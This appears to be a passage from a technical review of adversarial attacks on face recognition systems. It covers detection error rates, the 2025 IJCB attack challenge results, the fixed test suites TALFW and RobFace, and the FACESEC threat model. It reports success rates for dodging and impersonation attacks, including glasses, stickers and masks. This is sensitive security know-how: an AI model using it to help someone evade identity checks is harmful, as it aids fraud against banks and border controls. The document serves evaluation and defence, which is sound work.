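Whether it is better to reject altered images or tolerate them depends on what the attacker wants. At a passport gate, rejecting an altered photograph stops an impersonator, and an officer can then check the traveller by hand. Rejection does less against people who alter their online photographs to hide from a face search, because they still don't appear in the results if the search engine discards those photographs.

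Detecting altered images and tolerating them can both harm honest users. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and a purifier can smooth away fine texture in unaltered photographs, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*. A detector leaves the recognition model unchanged, but it sometimes rejects clean images.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

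A detector gives each image a score for how suspicious it looks and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold. Two rates describe its mistakes. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attack images that the detector accepts as clean. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of clean images that it flags as attacks:

$$
\text{APCER}=\frac{\text{attack images accepted}}{\text{all attack images}},\qquad \text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{clean images flagged}}{\text{all clean images}}
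$$

If a detector accepts 20 of 1,000 altered images and flags 50 of 1,000 clean ones, its APCER is 2% and its BPCER is 5%. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more images of both kinds, so APCER falls and BPCER rises.

The names come from an international standard for testing defences against masks, printed photographs and other objects shown to a camera. ISO/IEC (2023) restricts the standard to attacks at the capture device, so tests on image files altered after capture use its measures without following the standard itself. According to the online guide *ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, testers must report APCER separately for each type of attack. A system that blocks every printed photograph but misses half of all screen replays has an APCER of 0% for photographs and 50% for replays, and an average would hide the difference.

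In face verification, the *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. The EER allows comparisons between models with different thresholds, but it can make a model under attack look better than it would in use, because the tester finds the threshold after seeing the attacked images, whereas an operator has to choose one beforehand.

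The *area under the curve* (AUC) is another measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. For a detector, it is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Early detectors and unfamiliar attacks

A detector can learn the traces of particular attacks without learning what altered images have in common. Researchers therefore distinguish *seen* attacks, which produced some of the detector's training images, from *unseen* attacks, which did not.

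In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) showed that a detector can be much less accurate on attacks it wasn't trained on. They trained an existing detector on three gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) and tested it on equal numbers of real and altered faces, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector was 92% to 95% accurate on those three attacks, but only 69%, 50% and 50% accurate on three unseen attacks that warp the face or repaint its features.

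Deb and colleagues' own system, FaceGuard, trains a generator to produce altered faces, a detector to spot them and a purifier to undo the changes, so it needs no ready-made attack images. The generator is rewarded for varied changes so that the detector doesn't see the same pattern repeatedly. When Deb and colleagues finished the generator first and then trained a detector on its output, accuracy on the hardest attack, AdvFaces, was 52%. Training all three together raised it to 99.84%, probably because the detector saw output from every version of the generator during training.

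In tests on 9,164 real LFW faces and 54,984 altered ones, FaceGuard flagged 28 of the real faces (a BPCER of 0.31%) and accepted 46 of the altered ones (an APCER of 0.08%). The altered faces came from six attacks, none of which had supplied training images, and a single attack that warps the face accounted for 44 of the 46 accepted. These results are excellent, but the attacks were not all equally unfamiliar. Two of FaceGuard's three authors had also designed one of them, AdvFaces, and FaceGuard's generator takes the same general approach of learning to add a small change to each face.

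*Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2021) tested detection on a wider range of attacks. Its GrandFake dataset contains 341,738 real images and 447,674 attack images of 25 types. Only six types are adversarial attacks in this report's sense. Another six are digital manipulations such as face swaps, and 13 are physical spoofs such as masks, printed photographs and make-up. The table gives the share of attacks detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.2% of real faces.

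| Detector | Adversarial | Digital manipulation | Physical spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceGuard, original | 99.91% | 22.28% | 0.58% |
| FaceGuard, retrained on all 25 types | 99.86% | 41.56% | 4.35% |
| SSRFCN, a spoof detector | 0.25% | 0.76% | 93.19% |
| UniFAD | 92.56% | 97.21% | 98.76% |

Deb and colleagues built the UniFAD detector for this dataset. It sorts the attack types into four groups by how similar their features are in a neural network, then trains a separate branch for each group on top of shared early layers. It detected 94.73% of attacks overall. Covering many attack types made it less effective on adversarial faces, since it missed more than 7% of them, while FaceGuard missed about 0.1%.

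To test UniFAD on unseen attacks, Deb and colleagues trained it on 17 attack types and tested it on the other eight, repeating this with three splits. Average detection fell to 80.68%, so the share of missed attacks rose from about 5% to 19%. The test was still fairly easy because each split held out only a third of the types in each group, leaving attacks similar to every unseen one in the training data.

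The spoof detector's 0.25% conflicts with a more recent paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025), which reports that the spoof detectors in complete face recognition systems also stop many adversarial images. The models and thresholds differ, which may explain the conflict. A spoof detector that catches many adversarial images in one system may therefore miss nearly all of them in another.

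### Training on real faces alone

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, trained a detector without attack images. They left half of their real face images unchanged and added artificial noise to the rest. Some of the noise changed single pixels or small blocks at random, to imitate gradient attacks. Other noise consisted of faint colour patches around the eyes, nose and mouth, where attacks based on image generators tend to make changes.

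On eight unseen gradient attacks, the detector's AUC was at least 0.997 on LFW and between 0.917 and 0.997 on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs. On two unseen generator-based attacks, its AUC on CelebA-HQ was 0.966 and 0.897. By comparison, a detector that Wang and colleagues trained on FGSM images caught 99.9% of PGD images but none from Adv-Makeup, one of the generator-based attacks.

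The detector trained on LFW detected new attacks on LFW almost perfectly but failed on altered CelebA-HQ faces. Cameras, image sizes and backgrounds vary much more in practice than between two research datasets, so unfamiliar photographs may be a bigger obstacle than new attacks.

Detection also depends on the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained simple detectors on FGSM images at one strength and tested them at others. The table shows the share of altered images that each detector caught. Strength is the largest change to a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

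| Strength in the test | Detector trained at 3 | Detector trained at 5 | Detector trained at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 9.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 100% | 81.2% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

A detector trained on faint changes also catches strong ones, but one trained on strong changes often misses faint ones. Wang and colleagues ran their main test at 5 levels because they considered weaker attacks too ineffective to matter. In their check, gradient attacks at 5 levels fooled ArcFace less than 2% of the time, but each step was as large as the whole budget. In RobFR, BIM fooled ArcFace on half the pairs with changes of less than 2 levels. An attacker with full access could therefore use changes so faint that the detector trained at 5 levels catches fewer than one image in ten.

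The same low success rate raises doubts about what the detection scores measure. If most of the altered images didn't fool ArcFace, the detector was mainly finding harmless noise. The main test used finer steps, so more of its images may have fooled ArcFace. A more useful test would count only altered images that fool the recognition model, since these are the ones a detector has to stop.

In their 2024 follow-up, Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-designed noise with random variations on FGSM noise. The new detector reached an AUC of 0.993 on an unseen gradient attack on ImageNet. It took about 5 seconds per 100 images, while another detector with nearly the same AUC took almost 400 seconds, which would be too slow for a busy passport gate.

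### Purifying instead of rejecting

FaceGuard can also tolerate an attack. When its detector flags an image, the purifier estimates the alteration, subtracts it and passes the result to the recognition model. Deb and colleagues tested this on ArcFace, with a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs showing different people. Six dodging attacks, which try to stop two photos of the same person from matching, cut the share of correct matches from 99.82% to 34.27%. Purification raised it to 77.46%. On unaltered pairs the share was still 99.81%, because the system purifies only flagged images.

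In the same test, three adversarially trained versions of ArcFace matched only 11% to 17% of attacked pairs, fewer than ArcFace with no defence. In RobFR, by contrast, adversarial training greatly increased the size of the change an attacker needed. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. RobFR's white-box attacks make small changes to pixels, which adversarial training prepares a model to handle, whereas half of FaceGuard's attacks warp faces or repaint features.

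Deb and colleagues found that larger changes to a face image are easier to detect but harder to undo. A system that combines detection with purification can therefore reject the images it is unlikely to repair. The 2025 competition described next nevertheless scored the two separately.

### The 2025 challenge

Youverse, a Portuguese company, and the University of Coimbra's Institute of Systems and Robotics organised the Adversarial Attack Challenge for the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Teams in the detection track had to separate altered images from clean ones, while those in the resilience track had to build recognition models that still worked under attack.

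The organisers gave the teams clean images from CelebA and LFW and altered versions from ten attacks. Five are related to BIM and MIM, the step-by-step gradient attacks in RobFR. Three search for the smallest change that fools the model, one alters the most influential pixels, and one uses random mutation and selection instead of gradients. The organisers prepared the attacks against a published ArcFace model as a surrogate, so every attack on a team's recognition model was a transfer attack.

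The final test used a private set of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications, and four attacks:

- *SI-FGSM* combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image, so that the change transfers better to other models.
- *PI-FGSM* concentrates the change in small patches. It was also one of the ten training attacks.
- *Grid occlusion* draws a grid of black lines over the face.
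- The *most-significant-bit* attack changes the bit that has the largest effect on a colour value.

The test set had 11,000 clean pairs of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people. The organisers used these pairs to make 44,000 dodging attacks with all four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM.

### Detection: one winner and one empty entry

Tremoço and colleagues published five detection entries from four teams. They ranked the entries from 1 to 5 on each of four measures and added the ranks, so a lower total is better. One measure, F1, combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

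| Entry | APCER | BPCER | F1 | AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.967 | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.860 | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.950 | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.871 | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 16 |

SaeidUCC came first on BPCER because it accepted every image and therefore never rejected a clean one, but it caught no attacks. A detector that flagged every image would likewise have a perfect APCER, so neither rate is informative without the other.

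The winner, BioLab-0, is a small convolutional network. The team trained it to identify which of the ten attacks had produced an image, then added up its scores for all ten to decide whether the image was altered. BioLab-1 is a variant of the same network with a different number of training rounds and a different threshold. The two entries have almost identical AUCs, but BioLab-1 rejected nearly five times as many clean images, so much of the gap between first and second place probably comes from the choice of threshold.

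A BPCER of 3.47% would be hard to tolerate at a passport gate. Suppose one traveller in 10,000 presents an altered image. The winner would almost certainly flag that traveller, along with about 347 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in 350 would be correct. In the challenge, about 94% of its alarms were correct. The F1 scores imply that the test had only about 1.9 clean images for each altered one, so F1 is a poor guide to performance where attacks are rare.

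Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC was 0.773 on grids, while BioLab and Polish Samurai stayed above 0.93. Tremoço and colleagues say that this weakness explains Team-Roma's high APCER, but it can explain only part of it. If the clean images are the same for every attack, the overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for the separate attacks, weighted by their number of images. With *w* as the share of grids among the attack images,

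$$
0.9888 \le 0.773\,w + 1\cdot(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \le 0.049
$$

Grids therefore made up at most about 5% of the attack images. Even if Team-Roma had missed all of them, they would account for only about 5 points of its 8.73%. The rest must come from other attacks that it missed at its strict threshold.

The small share of grids also makes the winner's result look better. If the organisers divided the 44,000 dodging attacks equally among the four methods and included all 264,000 attacks in the detection test, there were 11,000 grids, or 4.2% of the total. With its APCER of 0.19%, BioLab-0 could then have missed anywhere from none to nearly 5% of the grids. Separate rates for each attack, as the ISO/IEC standard requires, would show the share it missed.

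### Resilience: what the winning score contains

The resilience track combined two measures in one score:

$$
\text{robustness score}=(1-\text{EER})\times(1-\text{attack success rate})
$$

Team-Roma won with an EER of 25.93% and an attack success rate of 30.84%, for a score of (1 − 0.2593) × (1 − 0.3084) = 0.512. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that guessed at random would score 0.25, because both of its rates would be 50%. The winning score was therefore about a third of the way from random guessing to a perfect score.

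Team-Roma used a FaceNet model and blurred each image before recognition. Gradient Ascent cleaned images with a restoration network and then used a ResNet-type model. SaeidUCC used adversarial training. The table below gives the attack success rate first, then the EER. It leaves out Gradient Ascent's second entry because its results were almost the same as those of the first.

| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | SaeidUCC |
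|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 4.11% | – / 12.90% | – / 39.24% |
| Dodging, grid | 71.09% / 24.17% | 73.15% / 30.09% | 53.83% / 42.82% |
| Dodging, most significant bit | 81.75% / 22.89% | 99.95% / 50.65% | 94.98% / 55.49% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63% / 11.68% | 27.57% / 16.65% | 41.15% / 39.74% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00% / 6.46% | 20.81% / 15.03% | 41.30% / 39.78% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84% / 7.09% | 13.87% / 13.04% | 46.82% / 41.09% |
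| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10% / 4.48% | 10.86% / 12.45% | 47.08% / 41.15% |
| All attacks | 30.84% / 25.93% | 35.44% / 34.35% | 52.50% / 49.62% |

The winner's results range from 6.1% success for SI-FGSM impersonation to 81.75% for most-significant-bit dodging. A single score of 0.512 describes neither case.

The SI-FGSM impersonation attack hardly affected any team. Team-Roma's EER rose only from 4.11% to 4.48%, and Gradient Ascent's fell slightly, from 12.90% to 12.45%. Many of the apparent successes against Gradient Ascent may involve strangers whom its model would have accepted anyway. Tremoço and colleagues credit blurring with Team-Roma's strong result, but no entry ran the team's model without the blur, so the effect of blurring can't be separated from that of a better recognition model. Blurring may also do less against an attacker who prepares for it.

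Team-Roma comes out ahead of Gradient Ascent-0 on the combined score because its EER without any attack is much lower. Averaged over the four SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM tests, attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time against Team-Roma and 18.3% against Gradient Ascent-0. The combined score is a reasonable way to choose a system, since a model that mistakes one person for another without an attack is of little use, but it doesn't show that Team-Roma had the better defence. The two teams' training data may also have differed, since Team-Roma started from a model already trained on CASIA-WebFace, a large collection of faces.

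SaeidUCC had the best score of all the entries on grids, 0.264, because its model was already close to guessing and its performance could not fall much further. The others scored between 0.188 and 0.219, below the 0.25 for pure guessing. The SaeidUCC model had an EER of 39% even on clean images, so it is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. By comparison, RobFR's adversarially trained models were about 91% accurate on clean LFW pairs.

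In the most-significant-bit test, dodging succeeded on 81.75% of pairs against Team-Roma, yet the EER was only 22.89%. Most attacked photographs therefore still resembled their owner more than a typical stranger did, but not closely enough to pass the threshold. A looser threshold would recover many of these matches but would also accept more than a fifth of strangers.

Team-Roma's overall EER of 25.93% is higher than its EER for any single attack. When one threshold is used for both dodging and impersonation, the scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap more than under either attack alone. A real system has the same problem because its operator doesn't know which attack to expect.

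Tremoço and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging across all teams. For the two attacks used for both goals, this holds for Team-Roma and both Gradient Ascent entries but not for SaeidUCC. The conclusion agrees with the earlier transfer results, in which dodging usually succeeded more often. The grid and most-significant-bit results can't support it because the organisers used those attacks only for dodging.

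### Are grids and changed bits adversarial attacks?

By the definition used so far, they can be, as long as people can still recognise the face. But unlike the others, these two attacks involve no search for a change that exploits a particular model. The same kind of grid goes over every face, much as a scratched lens would damage every photograph.

They also have no comparable perturbation budget. Colour values usually have eight bits, so flipping the most significant one changes a value by 128 levels, 16 times RobustBench's limit for small images. A model that withstands small hidden changes may not withstand such visible ones, and that failure is a different weakness.

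Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) presents the results as evidence that simple, cheap attacks can defeat biometric systems. This is a fair concern where no person looks at the images. A fraudster could upload a damaged photograph so that a bank's software doesn't match it to an account they already hold. But an officer would notice black lines across a visa photograph, and a simple image-quality check might also reject it. A grid of lines also can't make the software match a face to a chosen victim, so it is of little use for unlocking that person's account.

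Tests on damaged images are still useful for measuring tolerance to damage and for identifying detectors that recognise only fine noise. They should have a separate score, because combining them with the gradient attacks makes the overall score depend on how many damaged images the organisers happened to include.

### What five detection entries can establish

In the challenge, a small detector trained on ten attacks caught nearly all images altered by several other attacks, on photographs from a different source. This is stronger evidence than the early tests provide, because the organisers kept the final attacks secret and the detectors' designers didn't choose them.

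The published results can't show which kind of detector is best. Ten groups or individuals asked for the data, but the results cover only four detection teams, one of which submitted a detector that detected no altered images. The entries differ in network, training and threshold, so a difference in performance can't be traced to any one of these. Hundreds of thousands of test images make each error rate precise, but they don't make up for having so few detectors and only four attacks.

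None of the attacks was designed to fool a detector and a recognition model together, either, as *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* does with spoof detectors. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) notes that attackers can bypass many detection schemes. The winner's 0.19% therefore applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

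After the competition, Youverse released the benchmark, a dataset and the attack software, so other groups can extend the comparison. There appears to be no 2026 edition. At IJCB 2026, *Every Frame You Take* (Di Domenico, Pellegrini et al., 2026) reported on a challenge about using video to help detect *morphs*, images that blend two people's faces so that both can match them. Di Domenico and Pellegrini had been on the winning BioLab team. ACM Multimedia's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2026) involves adversarial attacks, but on programs that recognise AI-generated media.

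## Can a fixed set of test faces replace a new attack on each system?

The organisers of the 2025 challenge altered their test photographs once, using a surrogate model, and then ran every team's model on the same images. A developer could test each new version of a face recognition system in the same way. This would be as simple as measuring clean accuracy, without running an attack or having access to the model's internals. Two published sets can be used for this. TALFW (2020) is an altered copy of LFW, and RobFace (2025) is a collection of altered faces on which a model's scores should follow its scores on slower tests.

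### The cost of the slower tests

A white-box attack such as PGD typically takes 20 to 200 steps per image and needs the model's gradient at each step. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) timed PGD on nine systems and several types of change to a face. PGD averaged about 96 minutes per system for each type of change, and the slowest run took 27 hours. A developer would have to repeat this after every update, and a company that buys its system from a supplier may not have access to the gradients.

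Another approach is to work out how fast the model's output can change. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function *f* is the smallest number *K* for which

$$
|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|\le K\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_p \quad\text{for all } x_1, x_2
$$

For face verification, *f* can be the similarity between the photograph under attack and a fixed reference photograph. Suppose two photographs of one person have a similarity of 0.50, the threshold is 0.20 and *K* is 0.1. The similarity must fall by 0.30 to break the match, so the change must be at least 0.30/0.1 = 3. The true *K* therefore gives a lower bound on the smallest change that breaks the match.

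Finding *K* exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Zhang and Sun used CLEVER, which estimates *K* near an image from gradients at sampled points. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. CLEVER took about two and a half hours on average per system and type of change. It works only for changes measured by a norm such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, so it can't handle a turned head or a change of lighting.

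### TALFW: an altered copy of LFW

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, started from the standard 6,000 LFW pairs, which involve 7,701 photographs. They picked as few photographs as possible to cover as many pairs as possible, and altered the resulting 4,069 photographs using private surrogate models. They calculated each change on a cropped and aligned face, then mapped it back onto the full photograph so that systems that crop faces differently could use the set.

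The attack method DFANet randomly switches off some of the surrogate's internal outputs at every step. The attacker in effect faces a slightly different model each time, and a change that works on all these variants is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model. In an impersonation test with a budget of 10 levels, images prepared on a ResNet-50 with a basic iterative attack fooled a MobileNet 13.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% when DFANet was used.

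Half of the TALFW pairs show the same person, so a system that accepted every pair would be 50% accurate.

| Model or service | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Center-loss | 98.78% | 70.65% |
| SphereFace | 99.27% | 62.47% |
| VGGFace2 | 99.43% | 71.47% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.35% | 50.77% |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82% | 63.45% |
| Four commercial services | 96.95% to 99.47% | 69.28% to 73.90% |
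| ArcFace, ResNet-50, undefended | 99.78% | 54.15% |
| … with JPEG compression | 99.55% | 73.93% |
| … with blurring | 99.57% | 77.95% |
| … with adversarial training | 99.62% | 82.17% |

Every system does much worse on TALFW, but the ranking is hard to interpret. Center-loss is less accurate than either published ArcFace model on clean images but more accurate than both on altered ones. It may be more robust, or it may have less in common with the private surrogates.

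Zhong and Deng's transfer tests show that the choice of surrogate can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. With the basic attack, images prepared on a SENet-50 fooled a ResNet-50 52.1% of the time, while images prepared on a MobileNet fooled it only 12.9% of the time, even though the target was no more robust. With their strongest attack, the rates were closer, at 99.5% and 92.1%, but the same two surrogates still gave 88.4% and 64.8% when the target was an Inception-ResNet.

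TALFW could also make some defences look stronger than they are. JPEG compression raises accuracy by almost 20 points, but it may only damage the particular noise stored in TALFW's images. A fixed set can't be used to search for other noise that would survive compression.

### How RobFace selects its images

Five years before RobFace, TALFW could already test the robustness of any face recognition system without a new search, though Zhang and Sun describe RobFace as the first suite to do so. RobFace adds a wider range of changes and a selection step that fits the suite's scores to known results. Zhang and Sun built the published version, RobFace-01, in three steps.

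They first chose eight types of change. Two are pixel changes under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, and two are accessories (glasses and face masks). The rest are changes in lighting, pose and apparent age, and radial lens distortion. Each type has its own test set and its own limit. For example, glasses can cover no more than 5% of the image. A system's score on a set is the share of altered pairs that it still judges correctly.

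Zhang and Sun then made candidate images from 6,000 pairs in LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30, a set of photographs of people at different ages. They altered one photograph in each pair over 100 steps, following the gradient of a single surrogate, an iResNet with ArcFace loss. They kept the image whenever a step moved the similarity further in the wrong direction than any earlier step had. Each pair could therefore supply up to 100 versions, from almost harmless to very damaging. This range is useful because an image that fools every system, or none, can't separate a weak system from a strong one.

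The last step was to choose a small subset of the candidates. Zhang and Sun took five systems and measured their robust accuracy with PGD. Let $r_i$ be the result for system *i*. For each candidate *j*, let $z_j$ be 1 if the suite includes it and 0 if not, and let $e_i(z)$ be the number of selected images that system *i* gets wrong. The aim is then

$$
\min_{z}\ \text{corr}\big(e(z),r\big)-\lambda_1\big[\text{mean}\,e(z)+\lambda_2\,\text{std}\,e(z)\big]
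\quad\text{subject to } k_{\min}\le\sum_j z_j\le k_{\max}
$$

The first term is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pushing it towards −1 means that systems with higher robust accuracy under PGD make fewer errors on the suite. The mean rewards images that fool many systems, and the standard deviation rewards a wide spread between systems. Without the standard deviation, scores of 70.1%, 70.2% and 70.3% could correlate perfectly with the robust accuracy of three very different systems. This formula follows Zhang and Sun's stated aims. Their printed version has the opposite sign on the mean, which would favour images that fool few systems.

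There are too many subsets to check them all, so Zhang and Sun used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best selections found so far. They ran it for 1,000 rounds. It kept about 1.6% of the candidates, or between 1,251 and 3,360 images per set, with 2,334 in the glasses set.

### How well the scores track PGD and CLEVER

Zhang and Sun compared RobFace scores with PGD results on all nine systems, which include FaceNet, EfficientNet, GhostNet and LightCNN.

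| Type of change | Correlation with PGD |
|---|---|
| Face mask | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.99 |
| Pose | 0.99 |
| Lighting | 0.99 |
| Radial distortion | 0.97 |
| ℓ2 limit | 0.97 |
| ℓ∞ limit | 0.92 |
| Glasses | 0.90 |

The fit is closest for several of the natural changes, perhaps because poor lighting or a turned head causes similar trouble for most systems. An attacker who controls thousands of pixel values can tailor them to one model, so a shared set of images is less representative. For natural variation, testers may not need to alter photographs. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, assembled hard sets from unaltered images, including photographs of twins, and found them at least as difficult as existing sets with added artefacts.

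The correlations in the table include the five systems that Zhang and Sun used to select the images. The average is 0.95 on the held-out systems alone, compared with 0.99 on those five. Zhang and Sun mention three held-out systems, but removing five from the total of nine leaves four. If RobFace and PGD scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation above 0.95 would occur by chance about once in 40 tries with four systems and once in ten with three. Chance is unlikely to explain all the high correlations across so many types of change, but three or four systems are weak evidence that the suite can be trusted on every new one.

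The selection can also easily overfit, because it makes a yes-or-no choice for each of many thousands of candidates to match just five numbers. Zhang and Sun tested this on the glasses set by removing the mean and standard deviation from the objective. The correlation was then 1.0 on the five tuning systems but −0.83 on the held-out ones, which the suite ranked in nearly the reverse order. With both terms included, the held-out correlation was 0.99. Replacing the graded candidates with randomly sampled glasses lowered the correlation over all nine systems from 0.90 to 0.19.

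Agreement with CLEVER is much weaker, at 0.48 and 0.63 for the two norm-limited types. Zhang and Sun nevertheless describe RobFace on the project's web page as strongly correlated with both kinds of test. PGD and CLEVER agree with each other even less than RobFace agrees with either, so the low figures may reflect CLEVER's own errors. Even so, the figures give little reason to use RobFace in place of a Lipschitz-based estimate.

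Even a perfect correlation with PGD wouldn't make the scores interchangeable. If three systems score 10%, 30% and 50% under PGD and 60%, 70% and 80% on a fixed suite, the correlation is 1. The lighting set shows a similar gap despite its correlation of 0.99. RobFace can therefore help a buyer rank systems, but not check whether one meets a required level of robust accuracy.

Each score also combines dodging and impersonation, since the candidates include both matching and non-matching pairs. The objective doesn't fix the proportions of these pairs, so a stricter threshold could raise or lower a system's score depending on the mix.

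### Is it really 200 times faster?

Zhang and Sun claim a speed-up of more than 200 times. RobFace took an average of about 40 seconds per system for each type of change, on the same hardware as PGD and CLEVER. The reported timings make it about 50 times faster than PGD for LightCNN and 430 times faster for FaceNet, and more than 200 times faster for four of the nine systems. It was roughly 170 to 350 times faster than CLEVER. The claim is a fair average, and even the smallest speed-up cut the test from 19 minutes to 23 seconds.

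These figures exclude the time needed to build the suite. For each type of change, generating candidates took about 460 minutes and selecting from them took about 120. The builder also needs PGD results for the five tuning systems, which would add about 480 minutes at the average rate. Someone who builds a new suite would therefore have to test about 11 systems or versions before saving any time over PGD. Users of the published suite do not have to spend this time.

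### Does a secret seed stop developers from training on the test?

A developer can get a high score by training a system on the published images. To counter this, Zhang and Sun propose selecting a new set. The genetic algorithm starts from a random subset, which depends on a number called the *seed*. Many different subsets fit the objective about equally well, so a tester who runs the algorithm with a secret seed gets a suite the developer hasn't seen.

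Fine-tuning AttentionNet on RobFace-01 raised its score on the public glasses set from 0 to 0.98. The fine-tuned system scored 0.52 on a suite selected with a different seed. Testing with the new seed therefore exposed much of the inflation, but a tester who saw only the 0.52 would still rate the system far above its original 0.

Zhang and Sun attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, since fine-tuning on altered images is a form of adversarial training. This is plausible, but they don't report a PGD attack on the fine-tuned system, which could have confirmed it. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the pairs, because both suites draw on candidates made from the same 6,000 pairs. If the 2,334 images in the public glasses set were spread at random over those pairs, about a third of the images in a new set would be other versions of pairs the system had already seen.

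A more determined developer could train on the whole pool of candidates. Zhang and Sun have released their code, the surrogate is a known model and the photographs come from public datasets, so anyone could generate a similar pool. Changing the seed would do little to prevent this, so a tester would also need private photographs or private surrogates, like those Zhong and Deng used for TALFW.

Keeping the suite secret also uses up much of the time saved, because a new selection takes about two hours for each type of change, longer than the average PGD attack on one system. A new selection is still worthwhile if the tester can use the same secret suite on several systems, or has no white-box access and so can't run PGD. Testers who use different seeds would also need to know how much an ordinary system's score varies between suites, which the AttentionNet experiment doesn't measure.

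### Systems that the suite may misjudge

RobFace scores are most likely to be misleading for systems unlike those used to build and validate it. Its candidates come from one ArcFace surrogate, and all nine systems in the validation are convolutional networks. Changes prepared on such a network may transfer poorly to a transformer, which would then get a high score even if a white-box attack could fool it as easily as a convolutional network. A system that closely resembles the surrogate may instead score worse than its robustness warrants.

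Adversarially trained systems pose a similar problem, since Zhang and Sun don't list any among the nine. Transfer attacks succeed much less often on such models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) reports that images prepared on an IR152 surrogate with random transformations fooled an ordinary IRSE50 model 57.6% of the time and an adversarially trained one 20.5%. For FaceNet, the rates were 27.6% and 8.5%. The drop presumably reflects both real robustness and poor transfer, and a fixed set can't separate them. A suite tuned on undefended systems may also contain too few difficult images to show which of two well-defended systems is better.

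RobFace should work better for comparing successive versions of one system if the architecture and training method change little. Any mismatch with the surrogate then affects both versions about equally, and a sudden drop in the score is a good reason to run a full attack. If the developer changes the architecture or adds a defence, they would need to run PGD on at least a sample of pairs before trusting a higher score.

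## Do face robustness scores carry over to deployed systems?

A camera at a passport gate photographs the traveller in whatever light there is. A face detector finds the face, and the system then crops the photograph around it, moves the eyes and mouth to standard positions (*alignment*), and shrinks the result to the size the recognition model expects. Finally, the system compares the face with the stored one, using a threshold that an attacker usually doesn't know.

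Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* that much research on face attacks starts from images that are already cropped, aligned and resized. Attacks can survive the full process, since RobFR's transfer attacks often fooled a commercial service whose internal steps the researchers couldn't see. How often they survive depends on where the attacker enters the process. An attacker who uploads a photograph to a bank's website controls every pixel of the file, but not the cropping or the threshold. Someone who stands in front of a camera controls only what they wear, and the light, the lens and their own movement all affect how it looks in the image.

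### What an attacker needs to know

In 2021 Liang Tong and colleagues published *FACESEC*, a framework that separates four aspects of an attack on a face recognition system:

- the type of change: a faint PGD change to the whole image, a patterned glasses frame, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a grid of colours
- the attacker's knowledge: the system's architecture, its training data, both or neither
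- the goal: dodging or impersonation
- whether the attacker makes a new change for each photograph or one change for many people.

The experiments covered VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The main experiment used *closed-set* versions, which choose among 100 people who all appear in the training data. The table shows how often dodging succeeded, averaged over the five systems. An attacker who lacked the architecture or the training data prepared the attack on surrogate models.

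| Type of change | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 8 levels | 75.6% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Glasses frame | 10.8% | 13.0% | 54.8% | 99.2% |
| Stickers | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% | 97.4% |
| Face mask | 27.6% | 35.8% | 67.6% | 99.6% |

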